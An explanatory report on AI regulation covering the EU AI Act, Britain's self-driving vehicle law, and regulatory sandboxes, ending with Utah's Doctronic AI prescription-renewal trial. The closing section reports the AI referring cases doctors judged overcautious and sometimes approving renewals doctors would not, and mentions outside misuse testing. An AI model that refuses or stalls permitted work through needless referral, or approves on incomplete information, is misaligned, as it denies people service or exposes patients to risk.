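# How regulation may change for autonomous systems and general-purpose AI

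## How AI is regulated now, and what autonomy and generality change

Governments regulate AI through laws, official orders and technical standards that control how companies build, sell and use it. Much of this regulation is based on older laws for products such as machinery, medical devices and cars. Those laws were written on the assumption that a product's maker knows what it is for and that a person controls it from moment to moment. A chatbot that writes poems and legal contracts on request has no single purpose, while a self-driving car has one but nobody in it is steering. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, raise both problems.

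### Basic terms

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product, and a system is a model with a chat window or other controls added. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, published online by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. The same model may draft a wedding speech for one customer and summarise a patient's notes for another. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The newest flagship model behind a paid chatbot subscription is usually one, but the small program that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard is not.

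Officials cannot easily measure a model's capability, so legislators often use a compute threshold instead. A legal duty applies when training takes more than a set number of arithmetical operations, which is 10^25 in the EU. The threshold is a crude measure of capability because better training methods produce stronger models from less computation.

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each step. For example, an agent asked to arrange a weekend in Lisbon can compare flights, pay for one and add it to the calendar. The European Commission acknowledges that "AI agent" has no legal definition, but says the AI Act's definitions of systems and models already cover agents.

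Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, including tasks as different as bookkeeping, contract law and programming. The term has no settled legal definition. Madiega (2023), in *General-purpose artificial intelligence*, a research note for the European Parliament, already counted tools like ChatGPT as a new wave of AGI technologies, a much looser usage than most. Superintelligence, AI that exceeds people across most cognitive work, is even harder to define in a statute.

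The developer trains or builds a model, and the deployer puts it to use. If a bank screens loan applicants with a model from OpenAI, OpenAI is the developer and the bank is the deployer. EU law calls the developer a provider, and it doesn't count someone using AI privately, such as to plan a holiday, as a deployer. A company may also use its own model in-house, for instance to write software, months before releasing it or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment, and rules that take effect when a product goes on sale might not cover it.

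### Rules before harm and rules after it

Regulation can act before harm occurs (*ex ante*), as hygiene standards for restaurants do, or after it (*ex post*), as when a restaurant must compensate a diner it poisoned. The AI Act works mostly *ex ante*. It prohibits a few uses of AI and treats others as "high-risk", including uses in hiring and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must have risk management, activity logs, data controls and human oversight in place before the system reaches the market. When the European Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would carry no obligations.

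Regulating before harm occurs is appealing when the harm is a death, but officials must guess which products are dangerous, and when they guess wrong, makers of harmless products are restricted unnecessarily. Rules that apply after harm don't require a forecast, because a court can examine what happened. But victims are compensated only if they can prove the cause and the company can pay, and the damages from a large enough accident would exceed any company's assets.

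Governments have a range of instruments, here in rough order of severity:

- Disclosure: a company must publish or report what it does about risk, and may otherwise carry on. California's S.B. 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, works this way, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-model rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.
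- Audit: an outside body checks the company's work. Illinois legislators made outside evaluation compulsory in S.B. 315, while their counterparts in California and New York wrote the same duty into their bills and then took it out.
- Supervised trial: a regulator lets a company test a product for a limited time under an agreed plan, an arrangement that EU law calls a regulatory sandbox.
- Licence: the company may not begin until an official gives permission, which is what OpenAI advocated for powerful frontier models in 2023.
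- Emergency order: a government restricts a particular product at once, as the United States did on 12 June 2026 when it used export controls to block non-citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.
- Ban: nobody may sell or use the thing at all. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added one for AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

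Liability applies alongside all of these. A person who is harmed can sue, and a court decides who pays, whether or not the company had a licence or passed an audit. The order of severity is only approximate, since a demanding audit can cost a company more than a licence that officials grant as a formality. CSIS found that in the American states, the strictest proposals for frontier models failed, while milder ones close to existing industry practice became law.

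### One model, thousands of uses

The AI Act sorts systems largely by "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider plans for and describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the idea to product safety law and argue that it suited the statistical software European officials had in mind when they planned the Act. It did not suit GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in June 2020, which had no intended purpose. A general-purpose model can rank job applicants, mark exams and assess loans, which are all high-risk uses, even if its developer sold it for none of them. By March 2023, Madiega reported, scientists were warning that sorting by purpose would leave a loophole because the Act would cover particular applications but not the underlying model.

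The dispute that followed was about who should carry the duties. Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*, a history of the Act's drafting, records the main positions. The US government objected in 2022 that suppliers of general-purpose AI often cannot see how or where customers use it, so they would sometimes be unable to meet full risk-management duties. Ten civil society organisations countered that only a handful of companies, all of them rich, build these models, and that any flaw in a model appears in every product built on it. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards, writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, added that a deployer almost never has access to the training data or the power to make a supplier change anything. Both sides described the situation correctly, because the company that can change the model is not the one that sees how it is used.

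Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and rules out high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including the terms of service. This reverses the old default, but a provider can avoid the classification mostly by wording its documents carefully. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) points out that reasonably foreseeable misuse does not by itself form part of the intended purpose. The duties may then fall on the customer. Under Article 25 of the Act, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) sets out, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal position of the provider. A small recruitment firm could therefore be held responsible as if it had made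 a model that it cannot inspect. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, it is still unsettled whether authorities may look beyond a provider's stated intentions to how people actually use an agent.

The 2026 European ban on sexual images covers systems intended to produce them, but also any system that foreseeably and repeatably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. A provider therefore cannot avoid the second test by omitting that use from its marketing material. This approach suits a harm that everyone can recognise in advance, but it would be much harder to apply to a vaguer one, such as unfairness in hiring.

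### Actions that no person chose

Much of the law holds people responsible for their decisions. Traffic law punishes drivers, and in negligence cases courts consider whether somebody took reasonable care. Until recently, most automated tools did not change this. Boine and Rolnick give the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It was little more than a statistical regression on facts such as age and previous arrests. Some judges trusted its scores too much, but a judge still passed the sentence and was accountable for it.

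When an agent pays a bill or deletes a file, there is no such person at the point of action. A court has to look further back, to whoever built, configured or deployed the agent, and may find that each of them took ordinary care. Successive EU definitions of AI show the drafters coming to recognise this problem. In 2018 the Commission described AI as taking actions with some degree of autonomy. Its 2021 proposal left out autonomy and described AI as software that generates outputs for "human-defined objectives". The final Act restored "varying levels of autonomy" and allowed for implicit objectives.

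Widening the definition brings agents under the law but doesn't settle who is responsible for them. Human oversight, one of the high-risk requirements, is also harder to arrange when an agent takes hundreds of steps while its owner is asleep. The draft guidelines address a narrower problem. WSGR Data Advisor reports that they treat several agents as one system when their results feed into a single decision. A company therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by dividing a sensitive decision among parts that look harmless separately.

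### The drafting of the EU AI Act

Legislation takes years while AI models change in months, as the history of the AI Act illustrates. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's timeline. The proposal had no specific provisions on general-purpose AI, although GPT-3 had come out ten months earlier. Boine and Rolnick attribute this omission to path dependence, meaning that the Commission kept to the approach it had set out in a February 2020 white paper.

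National governments changed their approach to general-purpose systems as they negotiated in the Council. Open Future records that a late 2021 draft exempted these systems from the Act's duties on the grounds that they had no intended purpose. The French presidency reversed this in 2022 by including general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk use. Later that year, the Czech presidency left the Commission to work out the details after an impact assessment. The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

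Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that legislators were surprised by the popularity of ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a text with duties for the underlying models. Negotiators reached a political deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session, adding a stricter tier for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later, more than four years after the Act was proposed. Gstrein and colleagues see in the result a shift from reactive to proactive regulation. That is a fair description of what the rules require, although legislators introduced them largely in reaction to a product already in wide use.

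The duties in the older part of the Act, on high-risk uses, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but that date then slipped. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the duties to the arrival of technical standards, which were late. Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* quotes the head of a trade body for testing companies, who said that many member states had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming enforcement authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament briefing (Niestadt, 2026), reports a Commission estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The technology lobby CCIA Europe supported a delay but wanted fixed dates, while the consumer organisation BEUC opposed the delay.

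The final law sets fixed dates for the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, six days before the original deadline. It also confirms a grace period, under which a type of system already on the market when the duties begin may stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly.

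Fast-moving technology explains only part of this. ChatGPT did make the 2021 proposal outdated, but the Act was postponed because standards were late and national authorities were unprepared, problems that could have delayed a law on any product. The Act can also adapt somewhat, since the European Commission can revise the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold without a new law. Meanwhile, the technology has advanced well beyond GPT-3. In late 2026, the strongest models work as agents and can often complete, largely unaided, programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Mythos, which Anthropic released to a restricted group in April 2026, could, according to CSIS, find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own.

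### Collingridge's dilemma

The timing problem is older than AI. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, a government could control it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that people and institutions arrange their affairs around the technology, and those who benefit from its continued use resist control. General-purpose models reached that stage quickly. By March 2023, Madiega observed, many companies were already using them as infrastructure for their own services.

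Collingridge's advice for controlling technology, in Genus and Stirling's account, was to prefer decisions that people can later correct, keep several technical options open, and avoid depending on a few very large units with specialised and expensive infrastructure. A supervised trial with an end date fits this advice well, and better than a permanent licence, which the regulator must grant before much evidence exists and which may be hard to withdraw once customers rely on the product. The frontier AI industry, with its few developers and enormous data centres, is close to the arrangement he warned against. His approach also depends on people noticing mistakes while there is still time to correct them, and those who fear a sudden catastrophe from AI doubt that this will happen.

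## Britain's law for self-driving vehicles

British traffic law relies on a driver who must hold a licence, stay sober and stop at red lights, but a car that drives itself has no such person. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which became law on 20 May 2024, divides the driver's duties among a company, the person in the driving seat and, where nobody is in charge of the car, a licensed operator. The Act resulted from a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that advise on law reform. Most of the scheme is still a plan because ministers have yet to make the regulations it depends on.

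### Authorising the vehicle

A self-driving car will need two official approvals. The first is type approval, which every new model of car needs and which covers technical and environmental standards. The second is authorisation, which allows the car to drive itself. The transport secretary, in practice through the Vehicle Certification Agency, grants it to cars that pass a "self-driving test". To pass, a car must have a feature that its maker intended to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so "safely and legally".

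Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if no person is controlling it or watching the road in order to step in immediately. A system that needs an attentive driver therefore fails the test, however few mistakes it makes. The rest of the test is looser, since "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules.

The test also applies to particular places and conditions, so a car might pass on motorways in dry weather but fail in central London. Its authorisation must state where and when the car may drive itself, how to switch self-driving on and off, and whether somebody must be in the driving seat. Authorisation takes effect when the transport secretary enters it in a public register, which also names the company responsible for the car.

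### The careful and competent driver

The Act bases the acceptable level of safety on human driving. The transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. Nobody can authorise a car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

The Law Commissions had consulted on three possible standards for the machine: matching a careful and competent driver, matching a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and beating the average driver. When the government of the day proposed the first, 56% of respondents agreed and 39% did not, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation on a draft of the principles. Some critics thought the standard too low for a machine that never gets tired or drunk.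 Companies replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. The government has sided with the companies, partly because draft United Nations rules use the same benchmark. It also points out that the standard is higher than it sounds, because average drivers include people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

The ten draft principles describe how a car should behave, such as by obeying the Highway Code, anticipating hazards and taking care around cyclists. The government decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials will be too small to show whether a car has met it. That is a fair objection, but it means officials will judge a car much as an examiner judges a learner driver. Software may fail in situations that no examiner thought to test, where a person who had passed could fall back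 on common sense.

The best evidence on crashes comes from the United States. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, conducted and paid for a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. *Automated vehicles* reports that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, also using Waymo's data, found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

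A company's choice of method alone is unlikely to explain differences that large. But the comparison is with ordinary drivers in a few American cities, whereas the British standard is a careful driver on British roads. Waymo has also driven too few miles to compare death rates, since there is little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven in the United States. And Waymo's record is not evidence that another company's software is safe.

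### Who takes over the driver's duties

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably the carmaker or the firm that wrote the software, which is responsible for how the car drives. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. Its responsibility lasts for the life of the car, so it will need enough money to update the software of models it stopped selling years ago. A software update can change how a whole fleet drives overnight. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence that ran from December 2025 to March 2026, asked when an update should require a fresh authorisation.

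Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey and will need a person who can take over. While the car is driving itself, that person is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way it drives, even if it speeds or drives dangerously. *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), part of the official explanatory notes, links this immunity to civil sanctions on the self-driving entity, so that responsibility moves to the company.

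The user-in-charge must still hold a driving licence, stay sober and awake, and remain in the driving seat. According to the Department for Transport, that person may look away from the road and use the car's built-in screen, but not a mobile phone. The department says the screen will switch off when the car needs a driver. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or bad parking by someone who then leaves the car. It also does not protect a person who tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to.

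Robotaxis and delivery vans may have nobody in charge on board, but a licensed operator must then oversee each journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown or a passenger in distress. Its staff may send the car guidance from a remote centre, or perhaps drive it slowly clear of a problem. The government has not decided how many cars one remote assistant may look after, which will largely determine how much oversight the cars receive. Running a car with nobody in control and no licensed oversight will be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

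### Handing back control

A car that drives itself only on motorways must eventually return control to a person, who may be watching a film. It does this by issuing a "transition demand", a warning that starts a countdown. The car must keep driving safely and legally until the countdown ends. If nobody has taken over by then, it must still respond safely, for instance by stopping.

The Act requires a countdown long enough for the user-in-charge to prepare and take control, but does not specify its length in seconds. An existing United Nations rule on automated lane-keeping requires at least ten seconds. The newer UN draft for automated driving systems sets no minimum and leaves each manufacturer to justify its own. The Department for Transport has asked for evidence on how well people resume driving after their attention has been elsewhere. This matters because the user-in-charge loses immunity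 when the countdown ends.

### Investigations and penalties

Two sets of officials will look into accidents. Regulators, mainly from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and the Vehicle Certification Agency, will decide whether to penalise a company. Separate inspectors, modelled on those who investigate air and rail accidents, will look for causes without assigning blame. The inspectors can require the police to let them interview a witness first. Their reports may include facts that imply fault but not opinions about who is liable.

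The regulators can order a company to correct a problem or compensate other road users. They can also restrict, suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation. They can fine the company too, but ministers have not yet set the maximum. The Department for Transport cites precedents ranging from a flat £2 million in telecommunications law to 10% of turnover in gas law.

The Law Commissions preferred these civil penalties because criminal cases are slow, expensive and uncertain. Another reason to prefer them is that an order to repair software can correct every car that runs it, while convicting a driver corrects one person at best. The Act's criminal penalties for companies apply mainly to dishonesty and obstruction, such as hiding safety information from the regulator. A company that is honest with officials but does poor engineering commits no offence under these provisions, even if its car injures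 someone. Victims' families may find that hard to accept, because a human driver could go to prison for the same manoeuvre.

### A red light and an injured cyclist

Suppose the whole scheme is in force. A car is driving itself, with a user-in-charge in the seat, when it runs a red light and seriously injures a cyclist.

The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution. Under the Act, a car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence with a person in control, such as running a red light. The regulator can then act against the self-driving entity. It might order the entity to repair the software and pay the cyclist, or suspend the authorisation of every car of that type. A criminal case would require more than a traffic infraction. For example, an employee who destroyed test results to hide from the regulator that the car misread traffic lights could face up to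 14 years in prison.

If a self-driving car injures a cyclist, the car's insurer pays the cyclist first, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The cyclist must show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but need not prove that anybody was careless. The insurer may pay less if the cyclist was partly to blame. It can then sue the manufacturer under product liability law, or anyone whose negligence contributed to the accident. The difficult argument over whether the software was defective therefore takes place between companies, after the cyclist has been paid.

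All of this depends on knowing whether the car or the person was driving. The Law Commissions recommended keeping the relevant records for 39 months, which covers the three years people have to bring an injury claim plus three months to retrieve the data. The government is considering making this compulsory.

Suppose the car had signalled the user-in-charge to take over, and that person ignored the signal. If the car ran the light during the countdown, the user-in-charge keeps the immunity, because the car still had to drive legally. If it ran the light after the countdown ended, the immunity has lapsed and prosecutors can treat the user-in-charge as the driver.

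However, the car was also required to respond safely if the defendant ignored its demand to take over. If it ran the red light because it failed to do so, the defendant regains immunity. The defendant needs only enough evidence to raise the point, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This defence could often succeed, because a car that was stopping safely would seldom run a red light.

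The cyclist's position hardly changes, because the car's insurance must cover both human and automated driving. The manufacturer can argue in the later lawsuit that the user-in-charge ignored a clear warning, which strengthens its position. If the user-in-charge was also hurt, the same argument could reduce their compensation.

### What is in force

A cyclist injured by a robotaxi in London today would have less protection. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers there on 3 September 2026, with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel. The law firm Anthony Gold argues in *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) that a safety driver who must supervise the car appears to take it outside the 2018 insurance rule, which covers only cars that nobody needs to monitor. If so, the cyclist would have to prove negligence in the ordinary way.

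The 2024 Act already allows for driverless taxis through permits that exempt automated passenger services from taxi, private hire and bus law. For a taxi-like service, the local licensing authority must consent, but the law treats no reply within six weeks as consent. The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport and Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles closed consultation*, and the permit route opened in May. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that the route was still unused by early September, and that Wayve's cars run under ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver.

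Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* describes the permits and the duties on the supply of traffic information as the first significant parts of the Act to come into operation. The rest is not yet in operation. Ministers plan to put the safety principles to Parliament in 2027, according to their statement *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Until Parliament approves them, no car can be authorised in Britain, so nobody can be a user-in-charge or claim the immunity.

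A further consultation on the wider framework had not appeared by 24 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, more than three years after the Act passed (*UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

### California and the United Nations

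In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and let it go because the state had no way to ticket a car without a driver. Assembly Bill 1777, which the state passed in 2024, changed this from 1 July 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The notice itself carries no fine, but it goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls the company's permit to operate. California and Britain both act against the company, but Britain will also have powers to fine it and order it to compensate other road users.

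The United Nations regulation covers an earlier stage, the approval of the vehicle's design. A manufacturer would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. It would also have to keep monitoring its cars after sale. In June 2026, *Automated vehicles* gave early 2027 as the expected start date if countries adopted the regulation. Under common rules, manufacturers would not have to repeat tests in each country, but national law would still determine whom to prosecute or sue.

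### What would transfer to general-purpose AI

The British scheme relies on three features of cars that general-purpose agents mostly lack. The first is a bounded task, since a regulator can authorise a car for named roads and conditions and test it there. A general-purpose agent does whatever its user requests, through any software it can reach, so regulators have no comparable list of situations to test. They could authorise narrower uses, such as an agent that pays a company's invoices up to £500, and require technical limits on what else it can do. But that would leave the underlying model outside the scheme, much as the EU's original focus on intended purpose did.

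Driving also has a human benchmark, in the form of a licensing test, a published code and crash statistics. Some office work has professional standards that could serve the same purpose, and courts already compare an accountant's work with that of a reasonably competent accountant. A human benchmark is inadequate when an agent works at a scale no person could, because an agent that sends 10,000 messages an hour may be as careful as a human with each one and still do far more damage in a day.

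The definition of a traffic infraction would be difficult to borrow for a different reason. Under the Act, officials deciding whether a person would have committed an offence by driving as the car did must assume that nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind. This works for running a red light, which is an offence whatever the driver intended. But fraud, theft and computer hacking generally require intent or knowledge, so under the same rule an agent that emptied a bank account might commit no infraction. Legislators would have to write new offences that do not depend on a state of mind.

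The register would be the easiest feature to adapt to software agents, though only in part. Police can stop and seize a car, which is a single object with a number plate, but an agent may run as thousands of copies, for a few minutes each, on servers in another country. Listing every copy would be pointless, but a government could register the companies that offer agents and the models they use. This would identify a responsible company before anything goes wrong, which is the register's main purpose and something the law on software agents does not yet do. Such a register would not cover models that anyone can download and run privately.

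Other parts of the Act could be applied to AI because they have little to do with roads. A government could give AI companies a duty that lasts as long as their product is in use, make it a crime to hide safety information, and appoint inspectors who investigate the causes of accidents without assigning blame. The rule that the insurer pays the cyclist first would be harder to copy, because it relies on the motor insurance that Britain has required since 1930. A business can generally use an AI agent without insuring it.

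## Regulatory sandboxes in the European Union and Utah

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial that officials use to decide what the rules should be or how to apply them. Britain follows the opposite order for self-driving cars, which it cannot authorise until Parliament has approved a safety standard for them. The idea of a sandbox comes from British financial regulation. In 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks and other financial firms, began letting companies test new services on a limited number of real customers. Sandboxes have since appeared in transport, energy, telecommunications and health, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament.

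Some sandboxes leave every rule in place and help the company comply. Others offer a waiver, a regulator's promise not to apply a specific rule to a specific company for a set time. Suppose a start-up has software that reads X-rays. Officials could explain which tests and records the law requires and then watch a trial in one hospital. Or they could grant a waiver that lets the software do something the law reserves for a radiologist, such as telling a patient that a bone is not broken.

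The British sandbox both helped companies comply with rules and offered waivers. The EU's AI Act mostly helps companies comply, while Utah grants waivers. A trial without waivers can show that a product complies with the rules, but not whether the rules are necessary.

### Joining an EU sandbox

The EU AI Act's *Article 57* requires every member state to run at least one AI sandbox or share one with other countries. Article 58 left the details to the European Commission, which settled them in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487 of 10 November 2026. The regulation's introductory text, which Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces, opens the sandboxes to any provider the Act covers, whether a company or a public body. The provider's system must be new to the market or have changed substantially, according to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek business report on the regulation.

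Authorities may still turn down eligible applicants. They consider how unclear the law is for a product, how much regulators could learn from it, how innovative it is and whether it would benefit the public. They must answer within three months, and a rejected applicant can appeal. Small and medium-sized companies have priority if they have an office or branch in the EU. They take part for free unless their project causes exceptional costs, while larger companies may have to pay what the service costs the authority.

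The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) listed what a plan must contain, including the legal requirements under examination, an end date and, where the risks justify it, a procedure for reporting serious incidents. For example, a start-up with software that ranks job applicants might spend four months testing it for bias on old applications, then two months using it alongside a human recruiter.

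European law normally restricts the reuse of personal data for a new purpose, but Article 59 lets companies in a sandbox reuse it to develop AI that serves a substantial public interest, such as detecting disease or making transport safer. A company must show that anonymous or artificial data would not be enough, keep the personal data in a separate environment and delete it afterwards.

### Trials on real people

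Sandbox trials may involve real users, and Article 60 of the AI Act also allows companies to test high-risk systems on the public outside a sandbox. The company sends a plan to the national authority, and if the authority does not respond within 30 days, the plan is generally considered approved. The test may last six months and can be extended once for another six. Participants must normally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The 2026 amendment to the Act widened the option to test outside a sandbox from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

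A company that only wants trial data therefore does not need a sandbox. The sandbox adds official advice and protection from fines. If a participant keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities may not fine it for breaching the AI Act. Fines for breaching the Act's high-risk rules can otherwise reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The protection also covers other laws if the regulators responsible for them helped to supervise the trial and gave advice.

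The protection does not cover compensation, so a company is still liable if its experimental software harms a patient by recommending the wrong dose of a drug. The authority can also suspend or end a trial if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce.

### What a company leaves with

At the end of the trial, the authority writes an exit report on the results and lessons, and the company can ask for written proof of what it did. Neither document allows the company to sell the product. A high-risk system must still pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. The bodies involved must take the exit report "positively into account" and use it to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. In 2026, Vietnam similarly ruled that a trial certificate gives a company no right to deploy its product.

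This limits the damage a badly run sandbox can do, because a system that worked well for 200 volunteers still has to go through the ordinary checks. It also makes the sandbox less attractive to companies. A start-up may spend half a year working with officials and receive a report, while a competitor that is confident about the law goes straight to the assessment.

### Spain's pilot and the later deadline

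Governments originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties gave them another year, until 2 August 2027 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). Marcelin cites a count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern from August 2025, about a year before the original deadline, when Spain had the only working AI sandbox in the EU. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans.

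Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. That December, the Spanish supervisory agency, AESIA, published guidelines on complying with the Act, based on its experience with the sandbox. Companies that did not take part can also use them. But the guidelines are not evidence that the 12 systems became safer or reached customers sooner than they otherwise would have.

The new deadline leaves little time for other countries to repeat the exercise, because the duties on high-risk uses such as hiring begin only four months later. If a sandbox opened on the deadline, a company that applied that day could wait three months for an answer and have one month left for its trial before the duties began. Sandboxes that open early will be much more useful, and the regulation encourages governments to start pilots before they have formally named their enforcement authorities.

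### Utah's mitigation agreements

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and told it to study AI, protect the public and encourage innovation. The office can offer a company a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which changes how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency that regulates the industry must also agree. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes two early agreements, one for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and one for software that helps dentists make diagnoses.

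The best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a company that offers chatbot medical advice and video appointments with doctors. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the document is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state announced the trial on 6 January 2026.

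Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe medicines. Under the agreement, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. It also promises not to discipline a doctor for being named as the prescriber on such a renewal, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient.

The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more, and either side can end it at any time. It does not waive privacy or cybersecurity law, and patients who are harmed can still sue. Utah also cannot waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law, like state law, technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The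 trial therefore depends on the agency keeping to that position, which it could change.

### How the system renews a prescription

A patient who is running out of blood-pressure tablets proves their identity online and uploads a photo of the bottle or its label. Doctronic's system checks the prescription against Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and refers the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks whether the medicine is working and about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent lab tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy; otherwise, it refers the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist, who can see that an AI produced the renewal, can also refer it to one. Doctronic charges $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing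 prescriptions in Utah*.

The system can renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for a list of about 190 drugs. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The list includes vitamin D and hay fever tablets, but also apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The state calls these renewals routine, but some carry significant medical risk even if the paperwork is simple.

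Doctors' involvement is meant to decrease in three stages:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review a sample of 5–10% of renewals each month.

Becker's Hospital Review reported a longer first stage of 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the agreement refers to patients rather than prescriptions. The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI. It sets no score that the system must reach before doctors stop approving renewals in advance, so the state will have to decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

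### Results so far

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a progress report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed cases in which doctors disagreed with its system and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, although the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

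TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results after five months. The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

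In six or seven of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed a prescription that a doctor would not have renewed without more information. These are the most important cases in the trial because, in its later stages, the patient would receive the medicine before a doctor reviewed the request. Many may have been harmless, but the doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed a symptom it failed to ask about.

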